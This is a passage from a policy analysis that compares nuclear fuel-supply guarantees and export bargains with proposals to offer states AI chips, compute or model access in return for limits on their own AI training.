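Enriching uranium for one or two reactors makes little economic sense, so most of the objecting countries were defending an option they did not expect to use. A supplier can stop deliveries whenever it likes, but a government that signs away part of its right to nuclear energy under Article IV of the NPT would have to persuade the suppliers to restore that right. The countries that already enriched uranium would also keep their plants.

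They could point to several broken arrangements:

- **India.** In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel the reactors at Tarapur for their whole working lives. After India's nuclear test, Congress passed a law in 1978 that required customers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India refused, American deliveries stopped, and France took over the supply in 1982.
- **Brazil.** In 1974 the United States ran short of enrichment capacity and would no longer guarantee fuel for Brazil's planned reactors. A year later Brazil agreed to buy a complete set of fuel plants from West Germany, and it later developed its own centrifuges.
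- **Iran.** In the 1970s Iran lent more than $1 billion to a French-led enrichment company, Eurodif, and acquired a 10% stake. It received no enriched uranium from the company after the 1979 revolution, and its officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home.

Brazil developed the capability that supply guarantees were supposed to prevent, partly because its supplier was unreliable. The Indian cutoff is harder to condemn, because it was meant to stop fuel sales from supporting a country that had tested a bomb. A supplier cannot fully reassure honest customers unless it promises never to interrupt deliveries, but that promise would remove its means of punishing cheats.

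### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

A reserve outside any supplier's control might reassure states without domestic production. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium, provided that member states gave another $100 million. The United States gave $50 million, the European Union about $32 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *LEU fuel bank in Kazakhstan is inaugurated* (2017). The bank did not open until October 2019. The IAEA expects the original pledges to cover running costs until 2036.

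The bank holds 90 metric tons of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at a metallurgical plant in Kazakhstan, which would fuel a typical large reactor for about three years. The IAEA sets these conditions for drawing on it:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant, and the country cannot get fuel from the market or another government.
- The country has a comprehensive inspection agreement, and the agency's latest report found no diversion of nuclear material.
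- The agency's Board of Governors is not considering any problem with inspections there.

The agency's director general decides whether a request qualifies. Before the uranium ships, the country pays the full cost of replacing it. The country can use the uranium only as fuel for a power reactor.

The plant's operator said in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country had requested any of the uranium. The bank works like insurance, so it can be useful without being drawn on, but it is hard to tell whether it has changed any government's plans. A country can also use the bank without giving up the right to build its own fuel plants under IAEA rules.

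That probably made it easier to approve. Eight countries voted against a similar Russian reserve when it came before the IAEA's board in 2009. A year later, none voted against the agency's own bank, although six abstained, including Argentina, Brazil and South Africa. The agency's ownership may also have helped, since no single supplier could close the bank.

The bank's conditions rule out supply in most of the disputes that worried the critics. India would not qualify, because it does not accept inspections everywhere. A country is also excluded if its inspections are under discussion at the board, even if it later proves to have done nothing wrong. The bank is more useful against a shortage like the one that affected Brazil, but a poor country would still have to pay for the fuel.

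### The UAE's renunciation

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) went much further. It had already decided to buy fuel abroad when it negotiated a nuclear agreement with the United States, and in 2009 it made this policy binding. Article 7 of the White House's text, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), forbids enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the country. The two governments had signed an earlier version in January 2009, then reopened it mainly to add this ban. No US partner had accepted such a ban before.

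The American promise in return is weaker. The United States "shall endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" steps to ensure a reliable fuel supply. If the UAE materially breaks its promise, the United States can stop cooperating, end the agreement with 90 days' notice and demand its equipment and fuel back, though it must pay their market value. The agreement has no comparable provision for a failure to deliver fuel.

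The UAE still got the reactors and fuel it wanted. South Korean companies helped it build the four-reactor Barakah plant, and in 2012 it signed fuel contracts worth about $3 billion with six suppliers. Having several suppliers probably protected its fuel supply better than the American promise did. But the UAE was rich and had no enrichment plant to close, so its example may not persuade a country with less money or bigger ambitions.

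One clause protects the UAE if a neighbor strikes a better bargain. The United States confirms that its terms for the UAE will be "no less favorable" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. If they become less favorable, the clause works in steps:

1. The UAE asks for details of the neighbor's terms.
2. The United States provides them, as far as its laws and the other agreement allow.
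3. If the UAE asks, the two governments discuss amending their agreement to restore equal terms.

The clause gives the UAE a right to talks and does not automatically release it from Article 7. It also covers only agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation with the United States, and the 2015 deal in which the United States and five other powers accepted limited enrichment by Iran was of a different kind. Even so, the American congressman Ed Royce said in The Times of Israel's *UAE to US lawmaker* that the UAE's ambassador had told him friends of the United States would now want the same right to enrich. The embassy replied that the government had not formally changed its position.

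### What Saudi Arabia gained by waiting

Saudi Arabia refused the terms the UAE had accepted for more than a decade. Its own agreement with the United States, signed in July 2026, could allow enrichment after the two governments study the question for two years and both agree in writing. Any plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5% at first and to 20% after another study. The United States has never before given enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association.

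Inspections are also weaker. Saudi Arabia does not have to accept the Additional Protocol, which the UAE had to bring into force before American exports could begin. It will accept extra inspections only at sites involved in cooperation with the United States. This is a serious gap, because the crown prince said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb.

Press reports describe a possible "black box" enrichment plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association warns that knowledge could still leak during planning and that a Saudi government could seize the plant if relations broke down. A host government could also seize the chips in a foreign-run data center.

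Supporters of the Saudi agreement argue that Russia or China would otherwise supply the technology with fewer controls. The Arms Control Association answers that neither has done so and that both may prefer to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel. Supplier guidelines also call for the Additional Protocol or an equivalent arrangement before such a sale, but they are not binding.

The agreement went to Congress on August 24. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that it will take effect in December, although Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could obstruct it later. President Trump also insists that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel, but the agreement's text does not require this.

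Saudi Arabia does not yet have permission to enrich, but by waiting it has won a better position than the more cooperative UAE. A clause in the UAE's agreement now lets it ask for the same terms. In Verdier's framework, this clause turns a separate deal back into a uniform offer. In the worked example earlier, paying the high-cost state 9 would also raise the middle state's payment from 2 to 9. Such a clause makes it safer to join early and should make suppliers more cautious about rewarding a holdout, though it did not prevent the Saudi agreement.

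### Space launchers and missiles

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to another continent. A missile needs suitable guidance and a warhead that survives reentry, but the engines, fuel and structure can be much the same. India built its first Agni missile around a stage from its civilian launcher.

Seven rich countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrict exports of missile technology. Its members have a presumption against selling complete rockets, including space launchers, that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers. The regime has no treaty or inspectors, and it doesn't require members to help each other with civilian rockets. Countries that wanted to join had to negotiate their own terms, mainly with the United States.

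| Country | Joined | Gave up | Kept | Received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 1993 | The Condor II missile and its equipment | Civilian satellites | Membership, better relations with the United States, American satellite launches |
| South Africa | 1995 | Its space launcher and related long-range missile work | Civilian satellites | Membership, easier technology trade, an American satellite launch |
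| Brazil | 1995 | Long-range military missiles | Its space launcher program | Membership, easier technology trade |
| Ukraine | 1998 | A sale of turbines for an Iranian reactor | Scud missiles and its space launcher industry | Membership, American nuclear cooperation, access to the launch market |

As with the Gulf agreements, the countries with more to lose kept more of what they had. Brazil insisted on keeping its program, and Ukraine had inherited a large Soviet rocket industry that it could not close without heavy losses. Argentina and South Africa had weaker positions. Argentina's new civilian government wanted better relations with Washington, while South Africa was giving up its nuclear weapons and had found little commercial demand for its launcher.

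American launches partly replaced a national rocket for Argentina and South Africa. Satellites are useful wherever they are launched from, so losing the launcher hurt these countries less than losing the satellites would have. But Argentina later started work on another launcher. Brazil's program never reached orbit, and an explosion at its launch site killed 21 people in 2003.

Space launches also show how a supplier can abuse its position. In 1974 the United States launched Symphonie, a French-German communications satellite, on condition that its owners not use it commercially. The experience strengthened the case for Ariane, Europe's own launcher, which first flew in 1979.

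India's experience is an even closer match for an offer to supply a product without the means of making it. In 1991 Russia agreed to sell India advanced rocket engines and the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions, and in 1993 Russia withdrew the technology but sold India finished engines. India had not agreed to stop its own work, and it successfully flew an engine of its own in January 2014. Supplying engines without the technology may have delayed Indian production, but India still wanted to make its own.

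### A guaranteed reserve of AI access

An AI version of these bargains would offer a state reliable use of foreign models or computing power if it gave up large training runs. Existing proposals include parts of this. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues found benefit sharing that includes access to AI systems, and Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure as a benefit of their agreement. Neither is a guarantee like the fuel bank.

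| Element | Nuclear precedent | Version for AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access in return for restraint | GNEP and the UAE agreement | Models or computing power for states that forgo large training runs | Proposed in outline |
| A reserve | IAEA fuel bank | Chips or copies of models under an international body | Analogy |
| Rules for release | IAEA conditions | Release when a supplier cuts off a state that has kept the rules | Analogy |
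| Protected contracts | British fuel assurance | Promises by host governments not to interrupt AI services | Analogy |
| Equal terms | The UAE's clause | A right to match a neighbor's better access | Analogy |

Unlike a stock of uranium, a reserve of AI models would not be used up. An international body could keep copies of the leading companies' closed models at almost no cost, but it might never recover a copy once it released one. The companies would also fear theft, and some models might be too dangerous to hand over. The body could avoid handing over copies by running the models itself and giving states access over the internet. A halt to AI development would make the reserve more useful because no better models would replace the stored ones, although their knowledge of current events would become outdated.

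Computing power is harder to store than uranium, which keeps its value for decades. Chips become obsolete within years, and unused chip time is lost. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, the $150 million pledged for the fuel bank would rent about 370 H100s continuously for the 17 years that the pledges were meant to cover.

Even this reserve could provide a useful emergency service. A 70-billion-parameter model performs about 1.4×10^11 operations to produce a token, two for each parameter. If each chip performed 10^14 useful operations a second, a quarter of the speed assumed earlier for training, the reserve could produce about 23 billion tokens a day. In a country of ten million, that is 2,300 tokens, or perhaps 1,700 words, per person. Clinics and schools could keep working, but companies that relied on large numbers of AI agents would soon run short. The reserve would also need monitoring,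 because at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a training run on the same chips could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling in about a month.

Protecting contracts would cost less than keeping idle chips in reserve. Britain's guarantee of nuclear fuel supply relies on commercial enrichment contracts not being interrupted. For AI, several countries with large data centers could promise not to block services to any member of the agreement that had kept the rules, and to provide capacity for its most important users if another supplier cut it off. This would work only if those countries were politically independent of each other. If the United States controlled all their chips, it could pressure them all at once.

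The release rules would also have to work much faster than the IAEA's. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuelings, which leaves time to review a request, but a hospital can lose an online AI service in a moment. A workable rule might restore essential services within hours, examine any dispute afterward, and deny access only after a finding of serious cheating, so that an accusation alone could not shut a country out.

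Control over releasing the reserve would probably be the hardest point to negotiate. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, the United States or China could block help for a country that it had itself cut off. Giving the decision to the head of the technical body would only partly reduce this danger, because the Executive Council appoints that person. Small states would be better protected if the body had to release the reserve under fixed conditions and if the machines were in countries that neither power could easily control.

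## Access to chips, computing power and AI models

An emergency reserve would protect the access to AI that a country already had. Many of the governments that spoke at the United Nations in September 2026 wanted more access, so chips, computing power and models are natural things to offer in return for restraint. The United States and China already supply them to other countries, but mostly for reasons other than securing restraint.

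*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) distinguishes between sharing the inputs to AI development, sharing finished systems and sharing the money that AI earns. Inputs include computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Shared earnings work much like any other payment, but a country could use shared inputs or systems to break the limits it had accepted.

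### Five kinds of access

The main forms of access differ in how much a country can build with them and in whether the supplier can take them back.

| Kind of access | What the state gains | Domestic capability | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Dangerous use it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on its own soil | Hardware for any purpose, under its own laws | High, if it has engineers and electricity | Not after delivery, but it can refuse to sell more | Training new models, up to the limits of the hardware |
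| Foreign cloud computing | Computing power without buying hardware | Moderate (skills but no hardware) | Yes, at once | Training new models, unless the provider checks |
| Paid or subsidized model access | Use of the strongest models on offer | Low (mostly applications) | Yes, at once | Misuse that gets past the provider's filters |
| Open-weight models | A model to run and adapt in private | Moderate | No | Anything the model can do, with its safeguards removed |
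| Training of people | Engineers and researchers | High, if they stay | No | Depends on the hardware they can get |

Chips are the most flexible of these. A government that owns them can train a model, adapt a foreign one or run existing models, and it can keep its data at home. But each input depends on the others, as Dennis and colleagues point out, so a country gains little from chips if it has nobody who can program them. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In Sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023.

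Cloud computing provides similar computing power from a data center abroad. The customer avoids a large investment in hardware that soon loses value, and the supplier can adjust the capacity as needs change. Some providers rent out the hardware almost directly, which suits engineers who want to train models, while others supply ready-made tools for building applications. A provider can classify its customers' jobs and check that none is training a large model, which would make a limit easier to enforce. However, the customer's data may come under foreign law.

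Access to a finished model spares a country the cost of developing one, but it can still be expensive. At the start of 2025, ChatGPT's $20 monthly subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Anthropic charged about $18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to read a million tokens and write another million, or 17% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. Subsidies could help, but existing ones have been tiny. From January 2020 to September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million of financing to help other countries buy American AI.

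Developers in poor countries can adapt open-weight models without asking anyone, but criminals can also remove the models' safeguards. Such models also have a weakness as an inducement because, once a company publishes one, nobody can withhold it from states that refuse to join an agreement.

Training people has the most lasting effect. North Korea's Soviet-trained nuclear scientists kept their knowledge after the Soviet Union collapsed, and AI engineers would keep theirs too. The bigger worry for most recipients is that graduates will leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there, according to a 2022 count that Dennis and colleagues cite. A training program therefore works best when it comes with local jobs and computing power.

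### Leverage and independence

A supplier has leverage over a recipient only if it can withdraw what it supplies, but that ability also keeps the recipient dependent. The United States can fairly safely offer access to a model that runs on American servers, because it could cut off a country that started a forbidden training run. Because the access can be cut off, it does little for a government that wants sovereign AI.

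In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) worries about the opposite problem, that a state could break the agreement but keep the chips or models it received. He concludes that shared benefits must be both "empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection." No kind of access in the table fully meets both requirements.

A supplier keeps some leverage after delivering chips, because even if it cannot take them back, it can refuse to replace them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations make them outdated within a few years or even months. A country that wants to compete at the frontier therefore has to keep buying.

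This argument is strongest while AI is advancing quickly. Under a halt like the one in the MIRI draft, nobody would be training larger models and members would restrict research on better chips. Old chips would then lose their value more slowly. Suppliers withholding new chips might have to wait years for the old ones to wear out, which would weaken one of the main ways of enforcing the halt.

Manufacturers could instead build controls into the chips. Belfield describes several:

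- **Remote approval.** A small processor on the chip would need a signed certificate from the supplier at regular intervals. Without one, the chip would slow down or stop.
- **Location checks.** A server would send the chip a coded challenge and time the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometers away.
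- **Networking limits.** The manufacturer would restrict how quickly chips can exchange data, so that a buyer could not combine thousands of them for a large training run.

If chips needed remote approval to run, a foreign power could cut off access to them as easily as to a cloud service. A government that bought such chips would lose much of the benefit of owning them.

Limits on networking between chips look better suited to a bargain. The buyer could run models for hospitals and schools but would struggle to train a large one, and the chips would work the same even if the buyer and supplier later quarrelled. Chips limited in this way would be the closest AI equivalent of low-enriched uranium, and Belfield suggests that suppliers could sell them to countries they would not trust with ordinary chips. However, the largest models also need fast connections to run, so the limit would have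 to allow fast connections within small groups of chips. Better methods of training over slow connections would also make the limit less effective, and Dennis and colleagues think hardware controls generally still need substantial research.

### Proposals that tie access to restraint

O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI, modeled his Chips for Peace proposal on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. The United States and its democratic allies would lead a group open to most states that accepted three commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes. The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with poorer members. All members would work together to keep high-risk systems away from outsiders, partly by controlling exports of chips and large amounts of cloud computing.

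The benefits would compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls would keep outsiders from undercutting them. Each recipient could choose among subsidized access to models, help with adapting them, computing capacity reserved for running them, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the recipient states to help design the package from the beginning. He notes that some of them feel let down by similar programs at the IAEA, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

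Members would write the agreed standards into their own laws. An international body would inspect or evaluate member states, which would also assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules on money laundering. A state that violated the agreed standards could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software.

A small state would find O'Keefe's proposal much easier to accept than the MIRI draft. He would leave models without seriously dangerous capabilities to national governments, so Switzerland could probably train a successor to Apertus. An agreement that also banned such projects would need to offer larger benefits than his to make up for the added restrictions. He doesn't specify how much the leading states would have to contribute even under his milder rules.

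Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement relies more on permission to buy chips than on gifts. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check how well each country regulated frontier AI. Parties would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries the agency found compliant. A country that failed the check could improve its rules and qualify later.

Belfield would introduce the agreement gradually. Six companies, among them Nvidia, TSMC and Microsoft, could supply enough information for a first register of chips. Random audits and controls on the chips would come next, and parties would refuse sales to countries outside the system only after that. Most chip trade would continue as before, because the agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. It could start with only a few members, since few countries control the supply of advanced chips.

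He expects some countries to object that the agreement, like the NPT, allows some states a dangerous capability and denies it to others. Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which import many chips, might resent losing access until their regulators satisfied the agency. Permission to buy thousands of chips is worth almost nothing to a country that never planned to buy that many. The new agency would also promote wider access to AI, but the chip agreement itself would not provide it.

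Belfield also assumes that frontier training will still need enormous data centers. He uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's ceiling. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if training became far more efficient or developers could spread it over many sites.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology with training, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also covers what developing countries need to have in place before they can benefit.

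In the Oxford framework, restraint is one part of sharing AI well, while O'Keefe offers benefits partly as compensation for restraint. The Oxford framework may appeal more to governments that think they are owed access, but those governments have less reason to give up anything in return.

The American think tank CNAS (2025) advises the United States to support useful AI applications abroad, partly to reduce other countries' demand for frontier computing power of their own. This indirect method would not require a treaty, but a government that wants independence for its own sake would probably still build a national data center.

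### Redundancy, risk and coercion

Companies may spread AI so widely on their own that governments have little left to offer. By early 2025, people in most countries could use the leading chatbots, and users in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open-weight Llama models hundreds of millions of times. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score is also falling about thirteenfold a year, Epoch AI estimated in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology" (September 2026).

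Dennis and colleagues treat this redundancy as a possible reason against benefit sharing. It is an even bigger problem for an inducement, because a state has a reason to join only if members can get more than outsiders. Saving a dollar a month on a service that anyone can buy gives a state little reason to accept inspections. Leading states could widen the gap between members and outsiders by denying outsiders the service, but that would be more a penalty than an offer.

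Sharing can also increase the dangers that an agreement is meant to reduce. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access gives more people the chance to misuse AI, and that more developers may put pressure on everyone to shorten safety tests. They think the harm could outweigh the benefits. They recommend digital infrastructure and narrow applications for immediate action, which carry less risk.

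Offers of access can be hard to distinguish from coercion. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then relax the restriction in return for concessions. It could also let a country become dependent on a service, then threaten to withdraw it. Dennis and colleagues add that a supplier might forbid the recipient to develop competing models or require it to use only the supplier's cloud.

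An agreement to limit AI would include nearly the same ban on competing models. The ban would look much less coercive if the supplier's own companies had also stopped training larger models.

### The UAE's break with Chinese hardware

The United States has already used access to chips to win substantial concessions. In 2023 it began requiring licenses to sell advanced chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and several other countries. American officials feared that Chinese institutions were renting such chips abroad or buying them through shell companies. After months of negotiation, the Emirati group G42 withdrew its investments from Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and became a partner of Microsoft (Winter-Levy, 2025, *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread*). In return, it got access to Nvidia chips.

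The two governments agreed on much larger projects after President Trump took office. In May 2025 they announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The Saudi company Humain received permission for the same number.

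The UAE gave up a major supplier to get these chips, so it must have valued them highly. But the concession concerned its ties with China and the security of the hardware, and the announced terms did not limit the models it could train. CNAS recommended safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. Those safeguards would still allow large training runs.

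### The American chip rule of January 2025

Negotiating separately with each country took too long, so the Biden administration tried to replace these talks with a single set of rules. It put 18 allies in a group with almost no restrictions and continued to block sales to China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo. The remaining countries, which made up most of the world, could each import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, or 100,000 if they signed an agreement with the United States. Signatories had to align their policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

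Small orders did not count toward the cap. A company from the middle group could also buy up to 320,000 chips over two years if it met strict security standards and promised not to use them to violate human rights. The table shows how fast each quantity could train a model if a buyer put all the chips in one place and ran them at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Buyer | Maximum number of chips (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
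|---|---|---|---|
| Small order, no license needed | 1,700 | 6.8 days | 1.9 years |
| Middle-group country | 50,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| Middle-group country with an agreement | 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| Approved middle-group company | 320,000 | 52 minutes | 3.6 days |

The licensing rule was meant to keep the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries, and it left room for a great deal of AI development elsewhere. Even the chips in a small order that needed no license could exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a week.

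Signing the agreement would have brought most governments little benefit. It only allowed a country to buy a second quota of 50,000 H100s, which was no use to a country that could not fill its first. At 2025 prices, 50,000 H100s cost about $1.5 billion. Winter-Levy expected the rule to matter mainly to the few countries able to build major data centers.

Some countries objected to their place in the ranking as much as to the limits. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) report in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* that India and Israel complained about being left out of the favored group. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were left out too. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted the United States to admit more partners and tell the others clearly that they could move up, partly so that developing countries would not think the rule excluded them permanently.

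The American companies Nvidia and Oracle also lobbied hard against the rule, and an Oracle executive argued that Huawei would take over markets where the caps were low, according to CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025). Others replied that Huawei was struggling to make enough good AI chips. In January 2025, American officials saw no evidence that China could export many, and Winter-Levy thought this gave the United States substantial leverage, at least until Chinese production grew.

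The Trump administration withdrew the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) called the requirements burdensome and said they would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The rule did not last long enough to show how many governments would have signed an agreement to get more chips.

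The rule did restrict what other countries could develop. CFR explains that the limit of 320,000 chips was meant to keep an approved company about a year behind the frontier. But the United States imposed this restriction without asking other countries for consent, and a country that signed an agreement got a higher cap. A treaty limiting AI would instead need governments to accept a lower limit on their own development in exchange for some other benefit.

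Separate deals have become more important again. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned that the United States lacked the staff for dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions. They also listed what it might ask for in return for chips, including lower tariffs, higher military spending, less business with China and looser regulation of American technology companies. Each demand would use up leverage that could otherwise help secure limits on AI, and looser regulation could also make those limits harder to enforce.

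### The American export program

President Trump ordered a program in July 2025 to promote exports of complete AI packages, including chips, models, security and applications. The program is now called American SI Exports, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence". The Commerce Department had received 78 applications by July 2026, three times as many as it expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). David Fogel, a Commerce Department official, called the contest with China "a race America has to win".

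In November the department chose 33 groups of companies, led by 19 firms that include Microsoft and IBM, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the chosen groups get priority when officials review their exports. Other federal help is conditional, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026).

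The US government is mainly helping companies sell AI products abroad. The 2025 order told exporters to follow American export controls but did not tell them to ask buyers to limit their own AI development. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the program as a tool of foreign policy rather than just approve deals that companies would make anyway. If most of these deals would happen without the program, it gives the United States little to bargain with.

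### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organisation in July 2026, a year after proposing it. It reportedly has 29 founding members, and China reportedly offered 5,000 training places, an average of about 170 per founding member if no other country received any. Training 170 people could make a real difference to a state with only a handful of AI specialists, and China could not take their skills back.

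The offer continues the policy of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which made shared benefits one of its basic principles and promised poorer countries help with infrastructure and access to AI. The new organization gives China a regular way to deliver this help, and membership may encourage governments to support Chinese positions on global AI governance. The reported terms do not require members to restrict training runs, chips or research.

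None of these American or Chinese offers requires a state to limit its own AI development in return for access. The United States has asked for secure data centers, export controls and limited ties to China, while China has mostly sought partners. The offers show that governments value access to AI and that some will make concessions to get it, but nobody has yet tested whether a state would give up a national model for it.

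### Competition between patrons

An example shows how a rival offer weakens a condition. Suppose that access from one patron is worth 10 to a small state, but that accepting a limit on its own AI development would reduce the gain by 4, to 6. A second patron then offers access worth 7 without any limit. If it can accept only one offer, the state takes the second. To win it back, the first patron would have to offer access worth more than 11 or relax the limit until it reduced the gain by less than 3.

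The rival's offer would weaken the inducement much less if the state could accept both. The state would receive the 7 in any case and could gain another 6 by accepting the limit. Insisting on exclusive ties therefore requires a larger offer. When the United States made G42 give up Huawei, the chips had to be worth more to the company than everything it could get from China, even before anyone asked it to limit its AI development.

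Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement both rely on the United States and its allies, and could leave China outside as a competing supplier. China can compete without matching American chips by offering training, infrastructure and open-weight models. These may be enough for a country that mainly wants to use AI in schools and government offices.

States with small AI sectors can also turn to India and the Gulf states. Microsoft and G42 planned a $1 billion digital program in Kenya that includes a laboratory to help local developers. The UAE is also paying for a new supercomputer in India. India has shared its public systems for digital identity and payments with other developing countries and could add AI services to them. These countries can provide money, electricity and experience with local needs, but they depend largely on American chips. The United States could therefore require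 them to pass its conditions on to their customers, if it were willing to lose some sales to Chinese suppliers.

If the United States and China both refused to supply advanced chips and models to states that did not accept the same limit on AI development, the state in the example would no longer have an unconditional offer worth 7. It would gain by accepting any limit with drawbacks worth less than 10 to it. A small state would find it much harder to avoid the limit by switching suppliers, although open-weight models already in circulation would still make new access less valuable and smugglers might sell some chips.

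The MIRI draft's rules on chip sales would create part of this arrangement, but current policy conflicts with it. American officials describe their export program as a race against China, and the two governments have not agreed in their talks on what either may sell abroad.

Small states would also lose some bargaining power if the United States and China took a common position. With no rival to outbid, the two powers could cut their offer from 10 to just over 4, and the state would still gain slightly by joining. Small states would therefore do better to have the amount of access written into the agreement while the two powers were still competing for their support.

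## Payments and compensation

Some governments might prefer money to chips or models. Dennis and colleagues think governments may value money more than goods or services of equal cost because they can spend it on anything. How well a payment secures restraint depends on when the government receives it and how the two sides set the amount.

### Four ways to pay

Suppose a state could start a forbidden project worth 100 to it, and each year of delay costs it 10. A lump sum of 100 would compensate it in full. But once the state has the money, it can keep it and start the project anyway.

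Instalments solve part of this problem. If the state receives slightly more than 10 each year, once inspectors confirm that it has kept the rules that year, it has a reason to wait another year. The payer also risks much less money at a time. But the payments never end, and the state can ask for 20 a year if the project comes to be worth 200. The arrangement can also break down if the payer keeps advancing, as in Stafford and Trager's model.

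A payer could instead reimburse a state for the measured extra cost of following the rules. This limits what the state can ask for, since it has to document its costs, but it also rewards the state for inflating them. Under a UN carbon market in the 2000s, factories earned so much for destroying a waste gas from refrigerant production that some appear to have made more refrigerant to have more gas to destroy. Reimbursement also leaves a state no better off, so it needs some other reason to join.

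If the leading states offer a share of future AI profits, they pay little now, and a recipient that cheats could lose a growing income. But the recipient also earns more when the AI industry grows faster, so it has a financial reason to oppose strict limits.

### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The best-known attempt to buy nuclear restraint used goods instead of cash. In 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which began an 18-month crisis. It ended on October 21, 1994, when North Korea and the United States signed the Agreed Framework. The text, as published by the PA-X Peace Agreements Database, sets out this exchange:

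- **Reactors.** An American-led consortium would supply two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts by a target date of 2003. It is harder to make bomb material with such reactors than with North Korea's own.
- **Oil.** Until the first reactor was ready, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year, to replace the energy it gave up.
- **Freeze.** North Korea would shut down its existing reactor and related plants within a month, stop building two larger reactors, and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. It would dismantle everything when the new reactors were complete.

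The order of the steps gave both sides some protection. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium production until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before the consortium was required to deliver the key nuclear parts.

The freeze was very valuable because it limited how much plutonium North Korea could obtain. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the two unfinished reactors would have produced about 275 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015). That is enough for 34 bombs at eight kilograms each. The small reactor already in operation made about six kilograms a year, and its stored fuel rods contained another 20 to 28 kilograms.

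The United States, Japan and South Korea set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to deliver the goods promised to North Korea. Its annual report, KEDO (2002), puts oil deliveries at about 3.1 million tons by the end of 2001. This was nearly all that North Korea was due by then, but much of it came late. KEDO depended on voluntary contributions and had to borrow when oil prices rose. In 2001 it spent about $91 million on oil and still owed $34 million at the end of the year.

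KEDO also had to check that North Korea used the oil only for heating and electricity. It installed flow meters at seven power plants, but dust and the unsteady local power supply often made them fail. When a meter failed, KEDO provisionally accepted North Korea's own figures if they looked plausible.

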